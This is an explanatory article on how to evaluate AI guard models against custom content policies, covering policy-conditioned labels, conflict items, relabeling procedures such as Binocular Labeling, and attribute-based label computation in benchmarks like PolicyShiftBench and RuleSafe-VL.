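# Evaluating guard models on custom and previously unseen content policies

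## Why the correct label depends on the policy

Guard models are classifiers that judge whether content breaks a policy. The content may be a user's prompt, a chatbot's response, a social media post, an image, or an AI agent's planned action. Companies run guard models alongside their chatbots and agents to catch unwanted inputs and outputs, and online platforms use them to moderate what people publish. Most recent guard models are language models, or vision-language models when the content includes images, fine-tuned for this task.

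Early guard models worked from a closed list of harms. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which describes Meta's first guard model, lists six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. The model reads a conversation, answers "safe" or "unsafe", and names the category if the answer is "unsafe". A fixed-taxonomy guard learns a single set of harm categories in training and applies it regardless of the policy the operator supplies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that for older moderation classifiers, developers label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier infers the boundary from those examples. It "never actually sees the safety policy", so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

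Operators often need rules that no general list of harms contains. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, mention a human-resources chatbot that must not discriminate in hiring, a financial adviser that must enforce regulatory disclaimers, and an educational platform that must filter content by age. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, point to Air Canada, which became legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered customers by mistake. A list that covers violence, drugs and self-harm would not include a rule about refunds. Policies can also be long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's moderation policy and about 26,000 in Meta's.

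Newer guards therefore take the rules as an input. With each request, the operator sends the content and a supplied policy, meaning the written rules the guard should apply, and can change those rules without retraining the guard. This approach is now common. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a compact guard that accepts free-form text stating what a product requires or permits, and OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-written policies for a teenage audience. By October 2026 there were enough open models that ROOST, a non-profit for open safety tools, co-published a guide to choosing one. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) list "a model that ignores your community's policies" among the failures they hope to prevent.

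Majumdar's group observed this failure when they tested a version of Llama Guard on 1,000 randomly drawn Bluesky posts. The guard's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed violations against false alarms, was 0.14, while the general-purpose model it was built on scored 0.44. Adding the full Bluesky policy to the guard's input did not close the gap.

### One item, several correct labels

The correct verdict on a photograph of a badly ulcerated leg is to block it on a children's site that forbids disturbing pictures of the body, but to allow it in a nursing course that permits clinical images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents PolicyShiftBench, an image benchmark built around contrasts of this kind. One of its family-safe policies blocks disturbing images of tissue that its medical policy permits.

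The label is y = g(x, p), where x is the content, p is the policy and y indicates whether x violates p. Li and colleagues define the task this way, with p as a numbered list of rules, and also require the guard to give the numbers of the rules that the content breaks. *SingGuard* (2026) likewise defines the task so that the guard must decide based on the policy supplied at inference time, unlike in ordinary fixed-label classification.

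Ordinary safety benchmarks treat the label as a function of the content alone, y = g(x). ToxicChat, for example, attaches one toxicity label to each of about 10,000 samples from conversations between users and an AI system, and scores every guard against those labels. But the annotators worked from some definition of toxicity, and that definition is a policy, p₀. The label is therefore g(x, p₀), with p₀ fixed for every guard, and a high score shows that a guard's verdicts fit p₀. Outsiders often cannot check what p₀ was. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) found that most public benchmarks either do not disclose the guidelines their raters followed or specify them as loosely as "label hate speech".

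The alternative is a policy-conditioned label, which is the correct verdict for one item under one stated policy. Each test case then pairs an item with a policy, so 200 posts under five policies make 1,000 test cases, each with its own label.

The policy has to settle the case for g(x, p) to have a definite value. Chakrabarti and colleagues contrast a rule against "offensive content about protected groups" with a rule that defines a call for violence and lists the groups it protects. Readers fill the gaps in the first rule with their own sense of what is offensive, and a model can do the same while appearing to follow the text. The second rule leaves less room for this, particularly if its list of groups is unusual.

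Llama Guard's training used a small version of the two-input label in 2023. Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted every category that an example violated from the input and changed the example's label to "safe". In one of their illustrations, a chatbot advises a user who wants a tiger to steal one from a zoo. This advice falls under criminal planning, but if that category is removed from the list, the correct label for the same advice becomes "safe". This kind of training teaches a model to respect the removal of a familiar category, which is a much narrower skill than applying rules that weren't in its training data.

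### How a policy relates to the default harm notion

Training gives a language model a default harm notion, an idea of what is harmful that it can apply without reading any policy. How much a test reveals about the model's reading of a policy depends on how the supplied policy compares with that notion.

The correct label under a policy is often the one a guard model would give without the policy. If a forum forbids threats of violence and a user posts one, the guard would flag the post either way. Many platform rules are like this, since the people who write policies and the people who label training data share most of their ideas about harm.

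A policy can also be unrelated to harm. Hoover's group tested guards on rules from their dataset DynaBench, such as "Use no more than three sentences in a response". Under that rule, a guard should flag a four-sentence recipe but allow a two-sentence insult. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) object in *SafePyramid* that rules of this sort, such as "Never use emojis", make the task closer to general instruction following than to carrying out a safety policy. The objection is reasonable, because a guard that counts sentences correctly might still block every clinical photograph under a policy that permits them.

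The informative cases are conflict items, whose correct label under the supplied policy differs from the verdict of the default harm notion. The policy either permits what looks harmful or forbids what looks harmless. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both kinds by comparing a "common sense" verdict with the correct label under a written policy. An image of a couple embracing is safe by common sense but unsafe under a policy that prohibits any physical intimacy, while a sexually suggestive image is unsafe by common sense but safe under a policy with no rule against it.

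Piao's group applied five policies, from very permissive to very strict, to the same 62 pairs of images. The share of images labeled unsafe rose from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, so 59% of the images change label between those two policies. A classifier that sees only the image must give it the same label under both policies, so it will be wrong once on each of those images. Its accuracy over the two policies together therefore cannot exceed 70.5%, however well it recognizes what the images show.

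Piao and colleagues say that the extremes of that scale are deliberately odd, and their third and fourth policies are closer to common norms. Conflicts in real products are usually milder. For example, a medical assistant may need to bar sexual content but still discuss anatomy. *Shieldstral* (2026), which introduces a guard that takes its criteria as a question at inference time, gives the example of material that suits a cybersecurity research tool but could do serious harm on a mental-health platform. Conflict items are therefore likely to be a minority in any test that draws its content and policies from ordinary use.

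Unrelated policies do not need a separate group in the count, because for any given item and rule the default verdict either matches the label or does not. The four-sentence recipe looks harmless but breaks the rule, so it is a conflict item. A two-sentence recipe also looks harmless but follows the rule, so the default verdict matches the label.

### What overall accuracy leaves open

Suppose the correct label matches the default harm notion on 850 of the 1,000 pairs and conflicts with it on the other 150. A model that applies this notion perfectly, without using the policy, gets all of the 850 right and none of the 150, so it scores 85%.

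In general, if c is the share of conflict items,

accuracy = (1 − c) × accuracy on agreeing items + c × accuracy on conflict items.

For the model that never reads the policy, the first accuracy is 1 and the second is 0, so the total is 1 − c. With c at 5% such a model scores 95%, and perfect policy reading could add only five points. Overall accuracy also mixes very different kinds of guard, as four invented ones show for c = 15%:

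| Behaviour of the guard | Agreeing items | Conflict items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the default notion, never reads the policy | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Reads the policy, errs equally often everywhere | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Applies the default notion, follows the policy on one conflict item in three | 100% | 33% | 90% |
| Reads the policy, errs equally often everywhere | 90% | 90% | 90% |

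An operator with an unusual policy would much prefer a guard that scores 85% on both conflict and non-conflict items to one that scores 90% overall but fails two-thirds of the conflict items. Ranking by overall accuracy would put the second guard first. Overall accuracy also gives little indication of accuracy on the conflict items, which could be anywhere from 33% to 100% when overall accuracy is 90% and c = 15%. F1 is not a weighted average of the scores on the two kinds of item, but a model can still get a high F1 without using the policy if it does well on the non-conflict items.

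Applying a default notion of harm is only one way to score well while ignoring the policy. A policy-blind baseline is any classifier that labels content without receiving the policy or without using it. The simplest one labels everything safe. Only 2.7% of the random Bluesky posts that Majumdar and colleagues labelled were unsafe, so this baseline would be 97.3% accurate on them, although its F1 for detecting violations would be zero.

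Stronger baselines use clues to the label that test makers left in the wording. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, fitted simple classifiers that weigh which words occur in the content and have no access to the policy. On DynaBench, the best of these reached an AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen compliant case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They attribute the result to test makers choosing the label first and then writing text whose vocabulary reflects it. Such a classifier can then label even conflict items correctly, so a policy-blind baseline can score above 1 − c.

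An evaluation of whether a guard model follows the policy it is given needs separate labels for each policy. If the evaluation reuses an older safety dataset's single verdict for each item, it will mark a guard wrong for correctly applying a policy that requires a different one.

An evaluation also needs to vary the policy. The default notion of harm differs between models and can't be observed directly, so no single list of items will conflict with every model's default. But if two policies require opposite labels for the same item, a model that gives the same verdict under both must be wrong under one, whatever its default. The policy change must alter the correct label, though. Majumdar's group varied how much detail from Bluesky's policy they put in the prompt, and 95–96% of verdicts stayed the same. The models may have made little use of the extra detail, or the short version may already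 have been enough to decide most posts. Because the reference labels didn't change, the result is consistent with both explanations.

The remaining requirement is a score that a baseline that does not see the policy cannot reach. Sadhu and colleagues met it by crossing rules with scenarios. In an invented example, one rule requires companies to delete personal data within ninety days, and another requires them to keep it for at least ninety. One company deletes the data after sixty days and a second after four hundred. The first company complies only with the first rule and the second company only with the second rule, so neither the rule alone nor the scenario alone predicts the label. Across 200 such sets of four rule-scenario pairs, word-based classifiers scored an AUROC of exactly 0.500 even when they had both texts, because they weigh words separately and cannot connect a number in the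 scenario with the limit in the rule.

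## Relabeling the same items under several written policies

The most direct way to get policy-conditioned labels is to write several policies and label the same items under each. This only works if annotators apply the text even where they disagree with it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this prescriptive annotation, in which annotators encode the one belief expressed in the guidelines. In descriptive annotation, they give their own views, and the dataset becomes a survey of what people think. If annotators working under several policies revert to their own sense of harm, the labels converge and the conflict items, whose labels should differ between policies, disappear.

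### Binocular Labeling

Labeling thousands of posts by hand under twenty policies would take a long time. Chakrabarti and colleagues needed such labels to train and test CoPE, a small guard model that reads a supplied policy and answers 0 or 1. Their procedure, Binocular Labeling, has an AI system do most of the labeling and uses the system's inconsistencies to find unclear passages in the policy.

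Every policy defines the harm, lists violations and exceptions, and gives some borderline examples. The team used only English text and yes-or-no verdicts, and left out rules that would require outside knowledge, such as whether a claim is true or what its author intended.

1. A person drafts the policy.
2. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, rewrites the draft, changing the language as much as it can while keeping the meaning, format and length. The team lightly corrects the result, for example by replacing odd words.
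3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, labels a set of posts under the reworded policy and then labels the same posts under the original draft.
4. The team sets aside every post whose two labels match and reads the rest. For each mismatch, they keep the label that is more faithful to the original draft.
5. They revise the draft to clear up whatever caused the mismatches, with help from the explanation that SafetyKit gives for each label.
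6. They repeat the process with the revised draft until the two sets of labels agree at an F1 above 0.9.

Human labelers then review the remaining discrepancies and decide the final labels. The two versions of the policy are supposed to mean the same thing, so a verdict that changes between them suggests that the wording is ambiguous.

F1 here treats one set of labels as the reference for the other. Suppose SafetyKit flags 200 of 1,000 posts under each version, and 180 are the same. F1 is then 2 × 180 / (200 + 200) = 0.90, and the team has to read the 40 posts whose labels differ. If SafetyKit flags only 20 posts under each version and 18 are the same, F1 is still 0.90, but the team has only four posts to read. F1 does not count the posts that SafetyKit leaves unflagged both times, so the threshold shows little about how much human checking took place.

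### Five strictness levels and their small variants

This work produces one seed policy and its labels for a harm area. Chakrabarti's group made the seed policies moderate because such policies tend to contain many prohibitions and many exceptions. They then wrote four more versions of each, ranging from very permissive to very strict, by adding, removing, widening or narrowing those prohibitions and exceptions. Each version also went through Binocular Labeling, but in the last round the team adopted the reworded text as the final policy, so the five policies differ in vocabulary as well as strictness.

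For some of their seven harm areas, the team also made three to five small variants of each of the five policies. They removed a subcategory or definition, such as one protected group in a hate speech policy, and left the rest of the wording unchanged. This gave about 15 to 25 policies for each of those areas. SafetyKit relabeled the same posts under each variant, and the team reviewed the labels that changed.

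An invented example shows why both kinds of variation are useful. Consider three hate speech policies:

- The narrow policy prohibits calls for violence against people because of their race or religion.
- The middle policy also prohibits explicit claims that a group is inferior, and it adds nationality to the protected characteristics.
- The broad policy also prohibits implied insults, and it adds occupation to the protected characteristics.

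| Post | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Where the label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone should beat up the worshippers at that mosque." | Violation | Violation | Violation | Nowhere |
| "Foreigners are too stupid to vote." | Allowed | Violation | Violation | Narrow to middle |
| "You write well for a foreigner." | Allowed | Allowed | Violation | Middle to broad |
| "Someone should beat up every landlord in town." | Allowed | Allowed | Violation | Middle to broad |

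A guard that gives each post the same verdict under all three policies can get at most nine of the twelve labels right. The post about landlords is a conflict item under the narrow and middle policies, which allow it, because most models would presumably flag a call to beat people up. A real platform would probably prohibit it in a separate rule on violence, but these policies cover only hate speech.

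Varying only the strictness of the policy lets a guard take a shortcut. Each policy here prohibits everything the narrower ones do, so a guard could do well just by judging how nasty the post is and how strict the policy sounds. It would flag only the two threats under the narrow policy, add the open insult under the middle one, and flag everything under the broad one. This would get ten of the twelve labels right, with both errors on the landlord post.

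The small variants make this shortcut much less useful. Adding the word "occupation" to the middle policy makes the landlord post a violation and leaves the other three labels unchanged. The two versions sound about equally strict, so a guard has to account for the added word to label the post correctly under both.

### Errors that both versions share

Binocular Labeling sends a post to a person only if its two labels differ. With yes-or-no labels, two wrong labels always match, so nobody reviews a post that SafetyKit gets wrong under both versions. Suppose it mislabels 8% of 1,000 posts under each version. If the errors are independent, about 147 posts go to review and only about six mislabeled posts go unreviewed. If SafetyKit gets the same 80 posts wrong both times, no labels differ, F1 is 1, and all 80 errors stay in the answer key.

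The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same GPT-4 system processes both versions with the same default notion of harm. If it flags the landlord post under every wording of the narrow policy, a guard that correctly allows the post will be scored as wrong against the answer key. Shared errors are therefore most likely on conflict items.

Adding labels from other models would only partly help, because different models can interpret rules in similar ways. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, asked five open models whether chatbot responses complied with 56 rules adapted from the written principles for Anthropic's Claude models. When a narrow and a broad reading of a rule led to opposite verdicts, all five models leaned toward the broad reading on average. Models that share a leaning can agree on a label that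 the policy's author would reject. A better check would be to have people who have not seen the AI labels read a random sample of the matching posts, with more of the sample drawn from areas where the policy departs from common norms.

Chakrabarti and colleagues want policies that independent human readers apply in the same way, with an F1 of at least 0.9 between people. But their procedure compares one AI system's labels under two wordings, and the team revises the text partly so that SafetyKit can interpret it more accurately. A policy could therefore pass because it suits GPT-4, even if human moderators would apply it inconsistently.

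He et al. prompt one model to interpret the same rule using twelve strategies from law, such as reading the words narrowly or reading for the rule's purpose, and then revise the rule to reduce disagreement among the twelve interpretations. Test makers could use this method together with Binocular Labeling. With either method, a revision may produce agreement by changing what the rule means, so the policy's author should check the final text.

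The procedure also favors clear policies, while many real policies are vague. For 20 of the 56 rules tested by He's group, the five models lacked a consensus on more than half of the scenarios. For the rule that a response should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they lacked one on more than 85%. Chakrabarti's group accepts that highly subjective categories may fail the criterion. CoPE itself scored lowest on harassment, and the group could not tell whether inconsistent labels were the cause. But the group also points out that large platforms deliberately write black-and-white rules for frontline reviewers and mostly do not allow them to use discretion.

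This is a fair defense for platforms that have a policy team. But a guard's score on carefully refined policies may overstate how well it will handle the two paragraphs of rules a small company writes for its chatbot.

### Cases the policy does not settle

Careful drafting still leaves some cases ambiguous. If the middle policy in the example did not include the word "explicit", readers could reasonably disagree about whether "You write well for a foreigner" counts as a claim that a group is inferior.

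*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of disagreement from cases that individual readers cannot decide. In its example, a rule says that students cannot use AI for their homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself on course material. The rule neither prohibits nor addresses this, and a reader may be reluctant to say that the rule permits it.

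To detect such cases, they ask each rater whether the policy permits the case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. The rater's score x is 1 for "permits", 0 for "prohibits", and 0.5 if the answers are yes to both or no to both. If x̄ is the average over all raters, the disagreement score for the case is

d = 4x̄(1 − x̄).

The score is 0 when every rater gives the same definite answer. It is 1 when half of the raters answer "permits" and half answer "prohibits", but also when every rater scores 0.5. Splitting the score into two terms distinguishes these cases. Four times the average of x(1 − x) measures indecision within raters, and four times the variance of x measures differences between them.

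The two problems need different fixes. If a policy does not cover a case, the policy writer can add a rule that anything not prohibited is allowed. That rule would settle the quiz example, but settling the post about the foreigner requires a definition of what counts as claiming inferiority.

AI raters can help find unclear policies, though they are a weak substitute for people. Dong and colleagues applied 20 university speech policies to 20 cases based on real campus controversies. The ambiguity ranking from simulated raters correlated at 0.48 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity directly did worse. A correlation of 0.48 may be enough to choose which policies to look at first, but it is too low to decide which items have a correct label.

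Test makers can exclude unsettled cases, accept either verdict, or give credit for abstaining. Excluding them keeps disputed labels out of the answer key, but it also removes cases near the boundaries of rules, where guards may differ most. It also means that some items can't be compared across all the policies. If each of five policies independently leaves 10% of items unsettled, only about 59% (0.9⁵) have a label under all five.

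Accepting either verdict on a case avoids these gaps, but every guard then gets credit for that case. If a fifth of the cases are scored this way, a guard that is right on 80% of the others will score 84% overall.

Credit for abstaining comes closest to what many operators would want, since a person can then look at the case. However, the guard needs a way to abstain, which CoPE's 0-or-1 output does not provide. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system that compares each post with labeled precedents and refers the post to a person if no precedent is similar enough. The paper counts a referral as a missed example of the post's true class, so referring difficult posts lowers recall, the share of each class that the system identifies. It also defines coverage as the share of posts that the system decides without a referral.

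This scoring assumes that every post has a true label. On unsettled cases, abstaining should count as correct and a definite verdict as an error. For guards that can only answer yes or no, it is probably best to leave unsettled cases out of the main score and publish them separately, with a count for each policy.

### How SafeEditBench was labeled

To build the image benchmark SafeEditBench, Piao and colleagues started with unsafe images from the test set of LlavaGuard, an earlier image guard. They used Nano Banana, Google's image editor, to make a second version of each image without the harmful element, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators then labeled the images as safe or unsafe under each of five policies.

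These labels could not have come from the edits alone. Only half of the images are unedited originals, but 59% of all images are unsafe under the strictest policy, so some edited images must violate it too. For example, an edit can remove a weapon but leave a kiss, which that policy prohibits.

A guard might also get some labels right without reading the policy, by detecting any traces the editing left. Piao and colleagues had planned to turn safe images into unsafe ones as well, but Nano Banana does not generate explicit harmful content, so edited images are more likely to be safe than originals.

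Gemini, Google's language model, generated the policies at random. Some are much less clear than Binocular Labeling would require. The second-strictest policy has a rule called "Content Unbecoming" against material that is "counterproductive to social morale and spiritual well-being". Its examples, such as displays of luxury cars, would not settle how to label a photograph of a lonely man at a window. Annotators therefore rely more on their own judgment under this rule than under the strictest policy's ban on any image of a kiss.

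The benchmark is small, and reports of its size vary. Piao's group gives 128 images in one place and 62 pairs, or 124 images, in another. Song and colleagues list 601 evaluation items, probably counting image-policy pairs, since 124 images under five policies would make 620. For the most permissive policy, every accuracy that Piao's group reports matches a whole number of images out of 118, so the group probably scored 118 images under that policy. With 118 images, each one changes the accuracy by about 0.85 percentage points.

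### Updating labels after a policy revision

When an operator revises a policy, some labels in an existing test become wrong. Lu and colleagues built a benchmark around such a revision, using 50,000 public posts about antagonism between men and women from the Chinese social platform RedNote. Twenty expert moderators, working in five rounds, assigned each post one of four risk levels. In each round, a random 10% of the annotations went through double-blind review. If agreement did not exceed 95%, the moderators had to redo the annotations.

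The revision adds exemptions for four kinds of content: emotional posts without hostility (such as one about missing a former partner), constructive views on relations between men and women, legal or safety education that does not refer to current controversies, and factual accounts of one individual that do not generalize to a group. Posts that qualify move to a lower risk level, which changed 10,000 of the 50,000 labels. The moderators had also recorded whether an exemption applied to each post and why, so the benchmark has an old and a new label for every post.

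Annotating every post for exemptions takes a lot of work. Lu and colleagues describe a less laborious procedure for the library of precedents that their moderation system uses. When a rule is revised, they search the library for posts similar in meaning to some typical examples of the revision. They also search by keyword for the people or subjects that the revised rule concerns. Moderators read the results, correct the labels and recorded reasons, and keep a versioned list of the affected cases.

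The same procedure could update a test set, but any affected posts that the searches missed would keep their outdated labels. If the searches found 90% of the 10,000 affected posts, 1,000 would keep the wrong label, which is only 2% of the whole set but 10% of the posts on which the old and new policies differ. Moderators could estimate how many affected posts were missed by reading a random sample of the posts that the searches did not return.

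Better records from the original labeling would reduce this searching. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guidelines they relied on for each item, which ordinary labeling does not do. If an operator later narrows or deletes a rule, moderators would need to recheck only the posts that annotators had linked to it. A new prohibition may affect posts that aren't linked to any existing rule, so moderators would still have to search the content to find them.

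## Deriving labels from recorded facts and explicit rules

Relabeling requires someone to judge every item again for each new or revised policy. The alternative is to record facts about each item once, write every policy as a rule over those facts, and have a program compute the verdicts. If a photograph is recorded as containing beer but no pork, the program can label it under a policy that bans alcohol, a policy that bans pork, and a policy that bans both.

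In the earlier notation, the label g(x, p) becomes f_p(A(x)), where A(x) is the list of facts about item x and f_p is the rule that expresses policy p. Only recording A(x) requires interpreting the item.

### How PolicyShiftBench computes its labels

Song and colleagues built PolicyShiftBench this way. They divided image safety into seven risk categories: nudity, violence, regulated goods such as drugs and alcohol, brands and copyright, cultural and religious sensitivity, privacy, and text inside images. For each category they wrote three to five policies, 28 in total, for different settings such as a family site, a medical reference or a news archive.

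They also listed the yes-or-no facts, or attributes, that the policies in each category need. Some attributes, such as a visible license plate, are triggers that may justify blocking an image. Others, such as news reporting, are exemptions, contexts that may excuse a trigger. An attribute's role can change with the policy. For example, the catalog lists combat sport as an exemption, but the policy for schools blocks it outright.

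Three vision-language models annotate each image, one category at a time. Their instructions are to rely only on what is visible in the image and to answer "yes" or "no" for each attribute, with a level of confidence. A majority vote settles each attribute. The models do not decide whether the image breaks a policy.

For an image x and a category c, let A_c(x) be the voted attribute values. A policy p in that category is a rule that returns 1 for block and 0 for pass:

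z_{c,p}(x) = f_{c,p}(A_c(x)).

Each test prompt contains a bundle B with one active policy p_c from every category. The image is unsafe if any of the seven policies blocks it:

y(x, B) = 1 if f_{c,p_c}(A_c(x)) = 1 for at least one category c, and 0 otherwise.

The 28 policies can form 13,500 bundles, and the program could label an image under all of them from the same record. The benchmark uses only 2,000 of the possible instances, covering 265 images with an average of 7.55 prompts per image. Half of the labels are "block" and half "pass". Song's group favored images near the boundaries of policies, and 262 of the 265 images appear with both labels. A classifier that ignores the policy must make at least one mistake on each of those 262.

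### One drawing under two nudity policies

For a textbook drawing of human anatomy that shows genitalia, two of the ten nudity attributes are true. The drawing contains exposed genitalia or nipples, and it is medical or educational. The other eight attributes, which include artistic context and sexually suggestive acts, are false.

The catalog's strict family policy blocks an image if it meets any of eight conditions. One of these is exposed genitalia or nipples, which has no exemption, so the rule returns 1 for any image that shows either.

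The medical reference policy blocks exposed genitalia or nipples only if the image is not medical or educational. The drawing shows exposed genitalia or nipples, but it is medical or educational, so this condition is not met. The policy's other conditions concern sexualized minors, sex toys, suggestive acts and deep kissing. None of them applies, so the rule returns 0.

If the other six active policies all pass the drawing, it is unsafe with the family policy in the bundle and safe with the medical one. The two prompts then form a flip pair, meaning one item under two policies that require opposite verdicts. However, a policy from another category can remove the flip. One privacy policy, written for identity checks at a bank, blocks every image without an identity document or bank card. In a bundle with that policy, the drawing is unsafe whichever nudity policy applies.

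### Agreement between models and accuracy of the facts

The three annotating models were unanimous on 97.5% of the 475,569 attribute decisions they made across 8,973 images (53 per image). A two-to-one vote settled the rest. No decision remained unresolved, because three yes-or-no answers always produce a majority.

The unanimity rate is high partly because many of the decisions are easy, such as whether a photograph of a dog contains a bank card, cannabis or hate speech. The three models still split on 11,882 decisions, about 1.3 per image, and these may be concentrated in the attributes that decide difficult cases.

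As with Binocular Labeling, agreement can hide errors that the models share. Suppose that 180 of 9,000 images show pork. All three models detect pork in those images, but also in 90 others that show turkey bacon or veal. The vote is unanimous on every image and correct on 99% of them. But the benchmark favors images whose label changes between policies, and pork appears to change the label of 270 images between a halal policy and a liberal Western one, even though a third of those images contain no pork.

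Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, took precautions against such shared errors. Their benchmark has 2,166 image-text cases and uses rules from platforms such as Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. GPT-5.5 and Claude-4.6 each judged every case twice. Experts reviewed every case on which the four judgments differed, and audited a random 300 of the unanimous cases for mistakes the models shared. The experts adjudicated 1,161 cases and changed at least one part of the annotation in 440 (38%). These annotations were more complex than single attributes, so the error rate among PolicyShiftBench's split votes is probably lower, but PolicyShiftBench kept the majority's answer in all 11,882 of those votes.

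Song and colleagues had people check the computed labels. In a blind test, reviewers saw the image and the policies but not the computed label. Their answers matched it on 88% of items in the half of the benchmark whose policies also appear in the group's training data, and on 90% in the half with held-out policies. In a separate audit, reviewers also saw the computed label and judged whether it was reasonable. They accepted it for 95% of items in each half.

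Song's group attributes the gap between these results to the difficulty of the task, because a small clause can change the correct answer. This is plausible when a prompt contains seven policies. But people who have already seen an answer may tend to accept it, so the 95% could be too high. The paper also does not give the number of items audited. Even if 95% is right for the whole benchmark, about 100 of the 2,000 instances are faulty.

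The blind reviewers' F1 scores, 89.1% and 91.1%, are slightly higher than their accuracy, which means they correctly blocked more images than they correctly passed. If about half of the images they saw were violations, as in the full benchmark, most of their mistakes were blocking images that the rules allowed. They may have overlooked exemptions or relied on their own sense of harm.

### Distinctions that the attributes do not record

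If two images have the same attribute values, every policy based on those attributes gives them the same label. PolicyShiftBench records exposed genitalia and exposed female nipples as a single attribute, so a rule can allow a photograph of breastfeeding and block a photograph of genitalia only if another attribute separates the two.

PolicyShiftBench also records hate speech in an image's text as a single attribute, so its rules can't remove just one protected group from a hate speech policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues could make that change and have the posts relabeled. The benchmark mostly tests whether a guard identifies which kinds of content a policy allows, blocks or exempts. A guard could do well on it and still struggle with a policy that defines a familiar term in an unusual way.

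Test makers who add an attribute have to annotate the images again. With three models, one new attribute requires 795 answers for the 265 test images and about 27,000 for the whole pool.

### Differences between the text and the code

Each policy in the catalog has a description in prose and a rule in code. The label comes from the code, so a guard that follows the prose is marked wrong wherever the two lead to different labels.

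The anatomical drawing is one case where the description and the rule differ. The description of the general social media policy lists medical and educational content as allowed, but the rule exempts exposed genitalia only in artistic, cultural or sporting contexts, so the drawing is blocked. The description is also inconsistent with itself, because its list of blocked content has the same exemptions as the rule, so a careful reader could defend either allowing or blocking the drawing.

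According to its description, the policy for gaming platforms blocks terrorist symbols "without fictional framing", but no attribute records whether an image's framing is fictional. The code instead uses the nearest attribute, fictional graphic violence, which covers scenes with bleeding or dismemberment. It therefore labels a game screenshot that shows an extremist flag and no blood as unsafe, even though the framing is fictional.

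Translating prose into rules takes judgment, even for trained people. For RuleSafe-VL, two experts independently broke platform policies into single conditions and recorded how those conditions affect one another. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75 on the type of condition and 0.76 on the type of relation. A third expert resolved the differences.

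Code also hides ambiguity from the policy's author, because a program applies the same reading every time. Binocular Labeling can reveal an unclear passage when two wordings produce different labels. Test makers could look for these problems without images by listing combinations of attributes, asking someone who has not seen the code to judge each one from the policy's prose, and comparing those verdicts with the program's. The social media policy's rule uses seven attributes, so there are only 128 combinations to check.

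### Facts that contain a judgment

Song and colleagues describe attributes as observable facts rather than moderation decisions. This fits a license plate or a beer bottle, but other attributes require judging intent. Their definition of a knockoff product depends on whether its maker intends to deceive or to satirize, and a rude gesture counts only if the person makes it intentionally. "Hate speech" and "sexually suggestive" are already moderation concepts. For attributes like these, the annotating models may apply their default idea of what is harmful, and that judgment then affects the labels for every policy that uses the attribute.

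Exemptions are especially prone to this problem because they often depend on purpose. In the RuleSafe-VL rules, one condition overrides another in 31 places, and in 30 of them a purpose or rationale overrides a rule about visible content. When Lu and colleagues asked models to identify which conditions a case meets, most did worse on purpose conditions than on content conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 82.8% on content and 67.4% on purpose, while LlavaGuard had 83.7% and 35.9%. The anatomical drawing gets different labels under the family and medical policies because of the medical exemption. Annotating models may therefore be least reliable on some of the attributes that create flip pairs.

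RuleSafe-VL gives a case no final label at first if an unstated audience or purpose could change the outcome, which is true of 1,248 of its 2,166 cases. The benchmark then adds the missing context, such as an audience of children or a medical purpose, and experts label the case with it. The benchmark excludes cases that depend on other unstated facts, such as a user's history. PolicyShiftBench's annotators, by contrast, had to answer "yes" or "no" even if the image left the question open.

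Stating the purpose in the test case seems better for a policy test, because the guard's answer no longer has to match an annotator's guess about the purpose. But it also makes the task easier than real moderation, where posts rarely come with a reliable statement of purpose.

### Cost and errors compared with relabeling

If three judges read each of the 265 images under each of the 28 policies separately, they would make 22,260 readings. Three models that answer the attribute questions one category at a time need 5,565. Each new policy would add 795 readings with the first method and none with the second, as long as the existing attributes are sufficient. When a policy is revised, someone only has to edit the rule and rerun the program, without searching for affected items. However, designing the attributes and rules takes expert time, and for a test with two or three policies it may take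 more time than it saves.

The two methods also fail differently. A judge who misreads an image under one policy may still label it correctly under the next. A wrong attribute affects every policy that relies on it. Suppose the models vote that the anatomical drawing is art and not medical. The five nudity policies in the benchmark then give these verdicts:

| Nudity policy | Recorded as medical | Wrongly recorded as art |
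|---|---|---|
| General social media | Block | Pass |
| Strict family | Block | Block |
| Medical reference | Pass | Block |
| Lingerie shop | Block | Block |
| Creative community | Pass | Pass |

The mistake reverses two of the five labels. As a result, the family and medical policies wrongly give the same label, while the family and social media policies wrongly give different ones. A guard that interpreted the drawing and applied the policies correctly would lose credit.

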